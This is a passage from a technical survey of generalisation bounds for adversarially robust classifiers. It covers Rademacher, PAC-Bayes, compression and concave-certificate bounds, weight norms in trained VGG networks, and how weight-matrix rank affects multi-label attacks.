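Without the second sum, this would be the ordinary complexity, which is at most $Br/\sqrt n$ if $\|w\|_2 \le B$ and no input is longer than $r$. In the second sum, all the signs multiply the same number, so they mostly cancel and leave something of size $\sqrt n$. If the dual norm of the weights is at most $B_*$, the attack adds at most $\varepsilon B_*/(2\sqrt n)$ to the complexity. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most one unit per unit of margin, Khim and Loh obtain

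$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_\varepsilon(f) + \frac{2Br}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\varepsilon B_*}{\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $B = r = 1$, 60,000 examples, a 2-norm budget of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the last three terms are 0.008, 0.0004 and 0.017. The first replaces a term of 16.5, about 2,000 times as large, in the support vector machine bound of Tu and colleagues.

However, weights of length 1 may be too short to give a low training loss. Fawzi and colleagues found that digits scaled to length 1 were on average about 0.08 from the boundary of their linear classifier. A margin of 1 at that distance requires weights of length about 12, which raises the first term to about 0.1, but the bound would still be informative.

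Khim and Loh also compare the two approaches on the training sample. The Wasserstein approach adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the average hinge loss, because its attacker can split one budget among all examples, like the attacker of Xu and colleagues. The exact approach adds this amount multiplied by the fraction of examples whose loss is positive under attack. If that fraction is 5%, the Wasserstein approach adds 20 times as much.

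The direct approach gives a looser bound when there are many classes. In Khim and Loh's multi-class bound, the constant 2 in the first term becomes $8K/\gamma$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ is the width of the ramp loss. For ten digits and $\gamma = 1$, this increases the first term from 0.008 to 0.33. Khim and Loh think that covering numbers might remove this factor, and the network bound of Tu and colleagues indeed does not explicitly depend on the number of classes.

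### When the input dimension enters

$B_*$ can depend on the dimension $d$. Suppose the class limits the 2-norm of the weights to $B$, but the attacker's budget is measured in the maximum norm. The dual norm is then the 1-norm, which can be as large as $B\sqrt d$ when all the weights have the same magnitude. The attack's contribution to the complexity becomes $\varepsilon B\sqrt d/(2\sqrt n)$.

Yin and colleagues worked this out for maximum-norm attacks and a limit $B$ on any $p$-norm of the weights. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to attacks in any $a$-norm. They proved that the attack adds at most

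$$\frac{\varepsilon B}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(d^{\,1 - 1/a - 1/p},\ 1\big)$$

to the complexity. For 784 inputs, the last factor takes these values:

| Norm of the attacker's budget | Limit on the 1-norm of the weights | Limit on the 2-norm | Limit on the maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 1 | $\sqrt d = 28$ | $d = 784$ |
| 2-norm | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d = 28$ |
| 1-norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's contribution to the complexity does not depend on the dimension $d$ when $1/a + 1/p \ge 1$. Against a maximum-norm attacker, this requires a limit $B$ on the 1-norm of the weights. The attacker's whole effect, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, is then at most $\varepsilon B$ for any $d$. The ordinary part of the complexity depends on the dimension only through a factor of $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$, which is 3.8 for 784 inputs.

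The dimension factor can't be removed from the upper bound, because Awasthi and colleagues also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary complexity and at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the expression above. Reversing all the random signs leaves the average unchanged, and combining the two versions cancels either the data's part or the attacker's part, so the total can't be smaller than either part alone.

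In the 100-dimensional example, however, the best classifier has equal weights, with a 2-norm of 10 and a 1-norm of 100. To keep it in the class, the limit $B$ has to be ten times as large for the 1-norm as for the 2-norm, which puts the factor of $\sqrt d$ back into the bound. The 1-norm limit helps much only if a classifier can do well with most of its weight on a few input coordinates.

The attacker's term can be small relative to the ordinary term even when the dimension is large. With a 2-norm limit on the weights, its ratio to the ordinary term is $\varepsilon\sqrt d/(2r)$. The 2-norm of the largest maximum-norm attack is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the ratio exceeds one half only if the attack can be longer than the longest input. Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have a somewhat limited effect on generalisation, while Yin and colleagues emphasise that the dimension is unavoidable. Both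 conclusions are consistent with the same formula. It describes the worst classifier in the class, so the gap for a particular trained classifier can be much smaller.

Yin and colleagues tested the predictions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 random images, with a penalty on the 1-norm of the weights, and repeated this ten times for each combination of budget and penalty. As predicted, the gap between adversarial loss on training and test data shrank as the penalty grew. But a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean lower adversarial risk. A strong enough penalty sets every weight to zero, which closes the gap because the classifier then does equally badly on both sets.

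A second test, without the penalty, compared versions of the images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The largest version replaced each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$, and the smallest merged blocks of four, so that every image kept its 2-norm. The gap grew with the number of pixels. However, the same $\varepsilon$ is a stronger attack on the enlarged images, because changing four half-strength copies by $\varepsilon$ each moves the score at least as far as changing the original pixel by $2\varepsilon$. Going from 784 to 3,136 pixels is equivalent to doubling the budget, so the test can't separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attacker.

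Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) give better evidence for the choice of norm in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They calculated the error under attack of the linear classifier that adversarial training produces, rather than bounding the error of the worst classifier in a class. Their calculation assumes Gaussian inputs and applies in the limit where the dimension and the sample size grow in proportion. Penalising the dual of the attack's norm, which is the 1-norm for maximum-norm attacks, could give significantly better accuracy than other penalties, both with and without an attack. When data were scarce, the choice of penalty mattered more as the attack budget grew.

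## What do the bounds for deep networks on unseen inputs contain?

An attacker lowers every margin of a linear classifier by the same known amount, which makes adversarial Rademacher complexity easy to bound. In a deep network, the amount depends on the input and on all the weights. Khim and Loh left the deep case open in 2018, as did Yin and colleagues. Xiao, Fan, Sun and Luo gave the first bound for it in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2026.

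### Why the layer-by-layer proof fails

Without an attacker, a common proof removes one layer at a time. Take ReLU networks with $L$ layers, where layer $j$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $F_j$. Removing the last layer lowers the complexity by a factor of at most $2F_L$. Repeating this step until only a linear layer remains gives a bound of order

$$\frac{r\,2^L\prod_{j=1}^L F_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $r$ is the largest length of an input and $n$ is the number of training examples. Golowich and colleagues (2018) reduced the factor $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$.

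Each step compares two classes of networks on the same inputs, but under attack the inputs depend on the network, so removing a layer changes them. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, the input is $x = 1$ and the budget is 0.1. An attacker lowers the unit's output by moving $x$ to 0.9. If the last layer multiplies that output by $-1$, the attacker lowers the network's output by moving $x$ to 1.1 instead. Removing the last layer therefore leaves the smaller network with an input of 1.1, whereas its own adversarial complexity involves 0.9.

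Proofs based on covering numbers have the same difficulty. They approximate the first layer's outputs on the training examples, treat the results as fixed inputs to the second layer, and repeat this for each later layer. Under attack, the inputs to the second layer are not fixed, because they depend on every weight in the network, including those in later layers.

### Substitutes for the worst-case loss

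Researchers first replaced the worst-case loss with something easier to analyse. Khim and Loh's tree transform turns the network into another function, whose ordinary loss is never below the original network's worst-case loss. Standard theory then applies to the new function and gives a valid bound on adversarial risk. However, the bound includes the new function's training loss, which can be high even if the original network withstands every attack on its training examples.

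Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite program to compute an upper bound on how much a maximum-norm attacker can reduce the margin of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They subtract this bound from each margin. The bound depends only on the weights and the budget, so it is the same for every input, like $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in a linear classifier. Here too, the resulting loss can be much higher than the adversarial loss.

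Gao and Wang (2021) used the loss after a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves the input accordingly. This substitute can underestimate the worst-case loss, because a stronger attack may find a worse input. Their proof also assumes that the gradient of the loss has length at least $\kappa$ at every input, and the bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero. The earlier example $s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(100(x - 0.1))$ violates this assumption because it is flat around $x = 0$. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* still uses the method, with the same kind of assumption, for networks that reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements.

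None of these three results bounds the robust generalisation gap. Awasthi and colleagues did bound it, but only for two layers, by analysing the optimal attack directly. For $d$ inputs and $m_1$ hidden units, their bound on the complexity is of order

$$\frac{(r+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{m_1 d}\,\sqrt{\ln n}\;F_1F_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the factor $\sqrt{m_1 d}$ is about 885. The bounds for linear classifiers have no comparable factor when the attack and the weight limit both use the 2-norm. Extending the argument to more layers would require a formula for the worst input, and none is available for deeper networks.

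### One input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues found a proof that doesn't need the formula. To cover a class of attacked networks, one has to show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses, even though their worst inputs may differ. They find a single input, which they call an intermediate adversarial example, at which the two networks' losses differ at least as much as their worst-case losses do.

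The simplest case has one weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, and an attacker who wants to lower the output. Let $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and compare the weights 0.1 and $-0.1$:

- For $w = 0.1$, the worst input is 0.9 and the output there is 0.09.
- For $w = -0.1$, the worst input is 1.1 and the output there is $-0.11$.

The attacked outputs differ by 0.20. At input 1.1, the two functions give 0.11 and $-0.11$, which differ by 0.22, so 1.1 can serve as the common input. The input 0.9 can't, because the functions differ by only 0.18 there.

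The rule is to choose the worst input of whichever function has the lower attacked output. The other function's output at that input can't be below its own minimum, so moving it there can only widen the difference. Hence, for inputs no larger than $r$,

$$|\text{difference between the attacked outputs}| \le |w_1 - w_2|\,(r + \varepsilon).$$

Without an attacker, the last factor would be $r$. For weights between $-1$ and 1 and $r = 1$, ten functions cover the class to within 0.1, as in the earlier example of a covering number. If the attacker has a budget of 0.1, eleven functions are enough.

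The same argument works for any two networks and any loss, provided a worst input exists. For deep networks, the proof replaces the weight matrices one at a time with nearby matrices from a finite list. Replacing layer $j$ with a matrix within Frobenius distance $\delta_j$ changes the output by at most $\delta_j(r + \varepsilon)$ times the product of the other layers' norm limits. This bound holds at every input within the attacker's reach, so the proof doesn't depend on which input is worst.

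### The bound for deep networks

For attacks in the 2-norm and activations such as ReLU, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most of order

$$\frac{(r+\varepsilon)\;m\,\sqrt{L\ln L}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}F_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $(r + \varepsilon)\prod_j F_j/\sqrt n$, which contains only some of these factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Also in the lower bound? |
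|---|---|---|
| $r + \varepsilon$ | Greatest possible length of an attacked input | Yes |
| $m$ | Width, counting the input as a layer | No |
| $\sqrt{L\ln L}$ | Effect of the depth $L$ | No |
| $\prod_j F_j$ | Product of the limits on the layers' Frobenius norms | Yes |
| $\sqrt n$ (divides) | Sample size | Yes |

For two layers, the formula removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ from the bound of Awasthi and colleagues, which is about 3.3 for 60,000 examples. For attacks in the maximum norm, $r$ becomes the largest entry of any input and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$. This factor disappears if the limits apply to the sum of absolute weights entering each unit, much as a 1-norm limit removes it for linear classifiers. The bound for several classes has no separate factor for the number of classes, although the last layer's size and norm may depend on that number.

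The lower bound comes from networks that are linear classifiers. They have no nonlinearity, their first matrix has a single non-zero row, and each later matrix has a single non-zero entry, equal to its norm limit. Each network therefore computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with a weight vector whose norm can be as large as $\prod_j F_j$. A class that contains all these classifiers is at least as complex as they are, so the product of norms is unavoidable in a bound that must hold for every activation and dataset. However, all the matrices in this construction have rank 1, so their Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. The construction therefore gives no reason to prefer either norm when measuring a trained network.

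The bound depends on width because the proof covers the weight matrices themselves, as Tu and colleagues' proof does, and the number of matrices needed for that cover is exponential in the number of entries. The bound depends on depth partly because each layer adds parameters and partly because the layers share the permitted error. Xiao and colleagues consider the result comparable to an older bound for the setting without an attacker. The older bound's dependence on network size lies between $L^{3/2}$ and $L^{3/2}m$.

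The new bound contains the width $m$ even when $\varepsilon = 0$. Golowich and colleagues' bound for ordinary ReLU networks, of order $r\sqrt L\,\prod_j F_j/\sqrt n$, doesn't contain $m$, so its presence in the new bound comes from the method of proof, at least when there is no attack. When $\varepsilon > 0$, nobody has closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

In the earlier three-layer example, the main term of Tu and colleagues' transport bound was 41,500. For the same example, the new complexity term is about 108,000 with a 2-norm budget of 0.1 and all constants included. It is larger mainly because the Frobenius norms multiply to 125, while the spectral norms in the transport bound multiply to 1. Even with a norm product of 1, the new term would be about 870, far above the loss's maximum of 1.

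### Weight norms in trained networks

A vacuous bound might still indicate what makes the robust generalisation gap large. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG image classifiers, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained some normally and others adversarially, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The attack took 20 gradient steps during training and 40 during testing. For each network, they computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and divided it by the margin that 95% of the training examples exceeded. For adversarially trained networks, they measured this margin under attack.

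The resulting ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. The VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 had these errors:

| Training method | Inputs | Training error | Test error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unattacked | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unattacked | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

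The gap of zero arises because the network fails on every attacked image, whether or not it was in the training set. In the two rows with unattacked inputs, the adversarially trained network has both a larger norm ratio and a larger gap, as the theory suggests. But the two training methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the norms.

The bound explains less about the increase from 26.34 to 58.90 points, because both figures come from the same network with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase to the factors that the attack adds to the bound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, replacing $r$ by $r + \varepsilon$ adds only about 3%. The other added factor is essentially the width, which may appear in the bound only because of the way it was proved.

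Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, gives more direct evidence because it changes the norms without changing the training method. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, it reduced both the norm product and the robust generalisation gap. Stronger penalties, from 0.001 to 0.009, narrowed the gap further at first but also raised the training error. From 0.006 upwards, more than 5% of the training examples had a negative margin under attack. At 0.009, the error reached 90% on both training and test data, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The smallest norm figure Xiao and colleagues report for adversarial training in this series, $6.0 \times 10^{12}$, was still about three times that for ordinary training.

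They hypothesise that fitting attacked examples may require large weights, which then generalise poorly. On CIFAR-100 the adversarially trained networks again had larger norms, but they reached only about 20% accuracy under attack with all 50,000 training images, which makes trends in the norms hard to interpret. The computed bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceeded $10^9$.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and noise in the weights

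PAC-Bayes bounds measure a network's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. If adding random noise to the weights barely changes the network's scores, a rough description of the weights is enough, and the training sample can have had only a limited influence on that description.

The method compares the noisy weights with a prior, a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. Let the noise be independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the prior have the same noise but be centred at zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is then

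$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^L F_j^2,$$

where $F_j$ is now the Frobenius norm of the trained matrix itself. The penalty for unseen data is roughly $4\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$, so larger noise gives a better bound. But the noise must, with a probability of at least one half, change every score by less than a quarter of the margin $\gamma$.

How much noise the network tolerates depends on the spectral norms $s_j$. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give the underlying inequality: if layer $j$ receives noise $U_j$ with a spectral norm of at most $s_j/L$, the output changes by at most

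$$e\,r\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j\Big)\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\|U_j\|_2}{s_j}.$$

The spectral norm of a random $m \times m$ noise matrix grows only like $\sigma\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor, so width has a smaller effect here than in a proof that covers every possible matrix.

An attacker adds one complication, since noise in the weights can change which input is worst. Farnia and colleagues (2018) analysed specific attacks, including a one-step attack, and again had to assume gradients of length at least $\kappa$. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate their bound, in which the complexity contains an extra factor of

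$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^l s_j.$$

For three layers with spectral norms of 1, a budget of 0.1 and $\kappa = 0.01$, this factor is 31.

A later proof, from 2023, removes the factor by requiring the scores to be stable at every input of length up to $r + \varepsilon$. If noise changes no score by more than $\gamma/4$ at any of these inputs, it changes the worst-case margin by at most $\gamma/2$, even if the worst input moves. With high probability, the adversarial risk is then at most the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is below $\gamma$, plus a term of order

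$$\sqrt{\frac{(r+\varepsilon)^2L^2\,m\ln(Lm)\,\prod_j s_j^2\,\sum_j F_j^2/s_j^2 + \ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

The product now contains spectral norms, and the Frobenius norms enter only through a sum. For the three-layer example, the term is about 9 without constants, compared with about 800 for the formula with the product of Frobenius norms, though both are vacuous.

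Jin and colleagues extend the theorem from independent to correlated noise, which they argue describes trained weights more realistically. Their bound contains the logarithm of the determinant of each layer's correlation matrix and the spectral norms of the correlations between its rows and columns. Correlation doesn't lower this bound, because both quantities are most favourable when the noise is independent, but the result is a useful reason to penalise correlation during training.

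Yi and colleagues, who consider ordinary generalisation, criticise the usual practice of giving every weight the same noise level. A network may be very sensitive to some weights and hardly affected by others, so a single noise level has to be small enough for the most sensitive ones. They set the noise for each group of weights according to how strongly that group affects the output, which can lower the divergence.

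### Bounds from compressing the network

Sparsity, meaning that most weights are zero or nearly zero, offers another way to avoid counting every weight. Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, replace the trained network with a simpler one from a finite list. If the two networks' worst-case margins differ by at most $\gamma$ on every training example, then with high probability the simpler network's adversarial risk is at most

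$$\text{the share of training examples with a worst-case margin below } \gamma \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{length of the list})}{n}}\right).$$

The first part refers to the original network, but the guarantee on unseen inputs covers only the compressed one.

For a linear classifier, the method measures sparsity by the ratio

$$\bar s = \frac{\big(\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}\big)^2}{\sum_i|w_i|}.$$

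If 100 weights are equal, $\bar s$ is 100. If one weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0.0001, $\bar s$ is only about 3.9, although no weight is zero. Doubling all the weights doesn't change $\bar s$, unlike a norm.

Setting the classifier's smallest weights to zero compresses it. If every input entry lies between $-1$ and 1 and the attacker has a maximum-norm budget of $\varepsilon$, removing weights with a total absolute value of $t$ changes the worst-case margin by at most $(1 + \varepsilon)t$. If the absolute weights add up to 1, it is therefore enough to keep on the order of $\bar s(1 + \varepsilon)/\gamma$ weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the finite-sample penalty depends on this number instead of the input dimension. An older compression method based on random projections preserves $w \cdot x$ but not the 1-norm of $w$, and the effect of a maximum-norm attack depends on that norm.

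The bound for deep networks uses similar measures of sparsity for the weight matrices and does not explicitly depend on the input dimension or the number of classes. In a small experiment on MNIST, Balda and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly lowered their bound, while ordinary training did not. Adversarial training also seemed to make the weights sparser. In the VGG experiments, by contrast, it raised the norm-based quantity. The datasets and networks differ, but whether adversarial training appears to raise or lower complexity can evidently depend on whether the bound uses norms or sparsity.

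### Concave certificates

Chu bounds the complexity that the attack adds and leaves the ordinary complexity to other methods. Chu starts from a growth function $\Delta(t)$, the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause by moving an example by at most $t$. A Lipschitz constant bounds this function by a straight line through zero. Chu instead uses the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the growth functions of all the training examples, like a string stretched over their graphs.

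The earlier classifier gets every input right, and all inputs are at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. With the 0–1 loss, $\Delta(t)$ is 0 for $t < 1$ and 1 for $t \ge 1$. The loss jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The lowest concave curve above $\Delta(t)$ is $\min(t, 1)$, which gives 0.1 at a budget of 0.1, exactly the 10% risk found earlier for a limit on the average move. The method works for such average budgets because the curve is concave, so an attacker can't gain more than the curve allows by moving some examples far and others little.

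The curve can also give a tighter bound than a Lipschitz constant for activations that level off. When the input of a sigmoid moves by 8, its Lipschitz constant of 1/4 bounds the change in output by 2, but the largest possible change is about 0.96. Chu tested the method on a small tanh network that predicted travel times from 1,000 places in Madrid to the city centre. The concave certificate was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate at all the budgets tested, up to 0.001. But for ReLU and linear layers, the layer-by-layer version of the method reduces to the product bound.

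For adversarial complexity, the key observation is that the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\Delta(\varepsilon)$. The two complexities can therefore differ by at most the complexity of the growth functions. Chu bounds this by the largest average growth that any network in the class allows. For activations with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a loss with slope at most 1, this gives

$$\big|\mathfrak R(\text{worst-case losses}) - \mathfrak R(\text{ordinary losses})\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\max_{\text{networks}}\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|.$$

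The expression has no separate factor for width, depth or the length of the inputs. Depth still affects the bound through the product of layer norms, which grows with every layer whose norm exceeds 1. The right-hand side also lacks the factor $1/\sqrt n$. In a linear classifier, the attack raises every example's loss by a similar amount, and the random signs in the Rademacher complexity mostly cancel. In a network, the increase can differ between examples, and the proof treats every sign as positive, which removes this cancellation.

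For bounding a network's risk, the theorem has little advantage over a simpler argument. If $P$ is the network's product bound, an attacker can raise the ramp loss on any input, seen or unseen, by at most $\sqrt2\,P\varepsilon/\gamma$. We can add this amount to an ordinary generalisation bound without using adversarial complexity. In the three-layer example, the added amount is 0.14 for a budget of 0.1. This term again doesn't depend explicitly on width or depth, and it uses the norms of the actual network instead of those of the worst network in the class.

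Chu also proposes a generalisation bound that doesn't use Rademacher complexity at all. If the true distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance $\tau$ of the training sample, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most the height of the concave curve at $\tau$. The price is that a sample approaches its distribution very slowly in high dimensions, with $\tau$ shrinking only like $n^{-1/d}$. For 60,000 examples and 784 input dimensions,

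$$60{,}000^{-1/784} \approx 0.99,$$

while $1/\sqrt{60{,}000}$ is about 0.004. Halving $n^{-1/784}$ would take $2^{784}$ times as many examples, or about $10^{236}$ times.

Chu illustrates the benefit for large models with an example of 96 layers, a width and input dimension of 12,288, and a billion examples. The factor $m\sqrt{L\ln L}/\sqrt n$ is then about 8.1, compared with 0.998 for $n^{-1/d}$. With a trillion examples, the first would fall to about 0.26 and the second would still be 0.998. The comparison also leaves out the norms and constants. Chu applies the $n^{-1/d}$ rate to the complexity gap as well, but the $\varepsilon$ in that formula is the attacker's budget, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

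Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks in the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the maximum norm. The basic network had four layers and a width of 1,024. In separate tests, Chu varied the width, the depth (2, 4 or 6 layers) and the number of pixels (196, 784 or 3,136), with ten runs for each budget. The difference between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with depth or width, and it was larger for the smallest images than for the largest.

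These results are compatible with all the bounds, since a small gap can't contradict an upper bound. But they suggest that the explicit depth factor predicts the gap poorly. Going from two layers to six multiplies $\sqrt{L\ln L}$ by about 2.8, and the measured gap didn't grow by a similar factor. The test is limited because one-step attacks can miss the worst inputs and six layers is still shallow.

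## Does a low-rank weight matrix make a classifier harder to attack?

The bounds for deep networks discussed so far depend on norms, width, depth or sparsity, but not on rank. Yang and colleagues derive multi-label bounds that include the rank of every weight matrix, and conclude that low-rank classifiers are harder to attack. Later experiments suggest that low rank can also make attacks easier.

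### Two theorems for classifiers with several labels

A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each of $m$ labels applies to an input. For example, a security scanner may label an app as recording calls, reading private files and tracking location. The app's maker may want to flip the recording and file-access labels but keep the location label, so that the app looks like a parental-control tool.

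Let the correct labels form a vector $y$ whose $m$ entries are $+1$ or $-1$. As before, the linear classifier outputs $xW$ and the loss is $\|y - xW\|_2$. The sign of each output is the decision on one label. Suppose that no input is longer than $r$, that $W$ has rank $k$ and a spectral norm of at most $s$, and that $C$ is the larger of $\|W\|_2$ and 1. For attacks in the 2-norm, the theorem states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

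$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_0(f) + C\varepsilon + 96\sqrt{\frac{k\,rs\,(1+rs)}{n}} + \frac{12\sqrt\pi\,C\,(m+2r)}{\sqrt n} + (m+rs)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

One of the datasets in the paper, Creepware, describes 966 surveillance apps with 16 possible labels, and half of the apps serve as training examples. With $n = 483$, $m = 16$, $r = s = 1$ and 95% confidence, the terms have these values:

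| Term | Origin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\widehat R_0(f)$ | Loss on the unattacked training examples | Between 3 and 5 |
| $C\varepsilon$ | The attacker | $\varepsilon$ |
| Term with $k$ | The choice of $W$ from a large class | 6.2 for rank 1, 24.7 for rank 16 |
| Term with $m + 2r$ | The transport method, with $m + 2r$ as a limit on the distance between two examples | 17.4 |
| Term with $\delta$ | Chance variation in the sample, with $m + rs$ as a limit on the loss | 0.9 |

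The bound is vacuous for every rank because the transport term alone exceeds 17, the limit that Yang and colleagues use for the loss. The loss without an attack in fact always lies between 3 and 5, because the vector $y$ has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$ and the output has length at most 1.

For a network with $L$ layers, let layer $i$ have $d_i$ units, a weight matrix $W_i$ of rank $k_i$ with a spectral norm of at most $s_i$, and an activation with Lipschitz constant $\rho_i$. The bound becomes

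$$R_\varepsilon(f) \le \widehat R_0(f) + C\varepsilon + \frac{96\sqrt{mLs_L}}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^L k_i\sqrt{d_i s_i C_i} + \frac{12\sqrt\pi\,C\,(m+2r)}{\sqrt n} + 2m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the larger of 1 and the product bound $\prod_i \rho_i\|W_i\|_2$. The factor $C_i$ is the product of the last $i$ activations' Lipschitz constants and the last $i-1$ weight matrices' spectral norms, and it limits how much the last layers can amplify a change. The paper's main text has $d$ where the proof has $L$, apparently a misprint.

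The proof also requires activations with bounded outputs, such as the sigmoid or tanh, because it uses $d_i$ as a limit on the length of layer $i$'s output. ReLU outputs have no such limit, so the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, including the image networks in the paper's experiments. One could replace $d_i$ with the input length times the norms of the earlier layers, but this would add another product of norms to the bound.

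For example, a network might have three tanh layers, two with 784 units and the last with 10, one for each label. If each weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and the network is trained on 60,000 examples, the term with the ranks is about 94,300 when every matrix has full rank and 127 when every matrix has rank 1. Both values exceed the upper limit on the loss, which is $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$.

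Yang and colleagues take these formulas to mean that lower ranks and lower spectral norms make a classifier more robust. But a corollary in their supplement gives the linear bound without an attacker, which differs only in lacking $C\varepsilon$. Rank therefore has the same effect on the bound whether or not there is an attack.

### Where the rank in the bound comes from

The rank affects the bound through a covering number. A matrix $W$ of rank $k$ maps the vectors of length at most 1 to a $k$-dimensional set, so about $(1 + 2\|W\|_2/u)^k$ points are enough for every output to be within distance $u$ of one of them.

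The proof counts the outputs of a single matrix, but the generalisation argument has to cover all the matrices that training might choose. The $d \times m$ matrices of rank $k$ have $k(d + m - k)$ free parameters. With 784 inputs, 16 labels and rank 1, that is 799 parameters, whereas the exponent in the proof is 1. If a classifier has only one label, its weight matrix always has rank 1, so the exponent stays at 1 however many weights there are to choose.

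The proof also writes $xW - y$ as one larger matrix applied to $x$ and $y$ together, and assumes that the rank of this matrix is at most the rank of $W$. But the larger matrix contains an $m \times m$ identity block, so its rank is always $m$ (16 for Creepware), even if $W$ has rank 1.

A different argument gives a valid bound that still contains $\sqrt k$. A standard inequality for functions with several outputs limits the Rademacher complexity of these losses to $\sqrt2\,r\sqrt m\,F/\sqrt n$, where $F$ is the largest Frobenius norm in the class. A matrix of rank $k$ has at most $k$ non-zero singular values, so $F \le \sqrt k\,s$, and the penalty for limited data is at most

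$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,r\,s\,\sqrt{km}}{\sqrt n}$$

plus a term for chance variation. The attacker's part is again at most $\|W\|_2\,\varepsilon$ on every input, so we can add it separately and leave out the transport term. In the Creepware example, the displayed penalty is 2.1 for rank 16 and 0.5 for rank 1.

Rank is useful here only for limiting the Frobenius norm when the spectral norm is known. If we measure the Frobenius norm directly, knowing the rank doesn't tighten this bound.

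### What rank does to the attacker

For a linear multi-label classifier, let $w_j$ be the column of $W$ for label $j$ and $s_j(x)$ the label's score. The smallest change to $x$ that flips label $j$ has length exactly $|s_j(x)|/\|w_j\|_2$, as in a two-class classifier. This length doesn't depend on the rank of $W$.

Rank does matter when the attacker wants to flip several labels together. Suppose an input has two labels, both correctly positive, with scores of 1 and weight vectors of length 1:

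- If the weight vectors are at right angles, $W$ has rank 2. Flipping one label takes a change of length 1, and flipping both takes $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.
- If the weight vectors are the same, $W$ has rank 1. A change of length 1 flips both labels.
- If the weight vectors point in opposite directions, $W$ also has rank 1, but no change can flip both labels, because lowering one score raises the other.

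With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can therefore flip one label at rank 2 and either one or two at rank 1. All three matrices have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt2$, but the spectral norm is 1 at rank 2 and $\sqrt2$ at rank 1, so the attacker's term in the bound is larger at rank 1 in this example.

### A greedy search for labels that flip together

Finding the largest set of labels that an attacker can flip within a budget is NP-hard in general. With 20 labels there are over a million possible sets. Yang and colleagues therefore build up one set step by step, with an algorithm they call Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE):

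1. Start with an empty set of labels and no change to the input.
2. For each label outside the set, divide the size of its current score by the length of that score's gradient. To first order, this is the distance to the point where the label flips.
3. Add one of the labels with the smallest distances, chosen at random.
4. Run an attack that tries to flip every label in the set and leave the others as they are.
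5. Repeat from step 2 with the new input, until the change reaches the budget or the set contains every label.

The average size of the set over many inputs is their measure of attackability.

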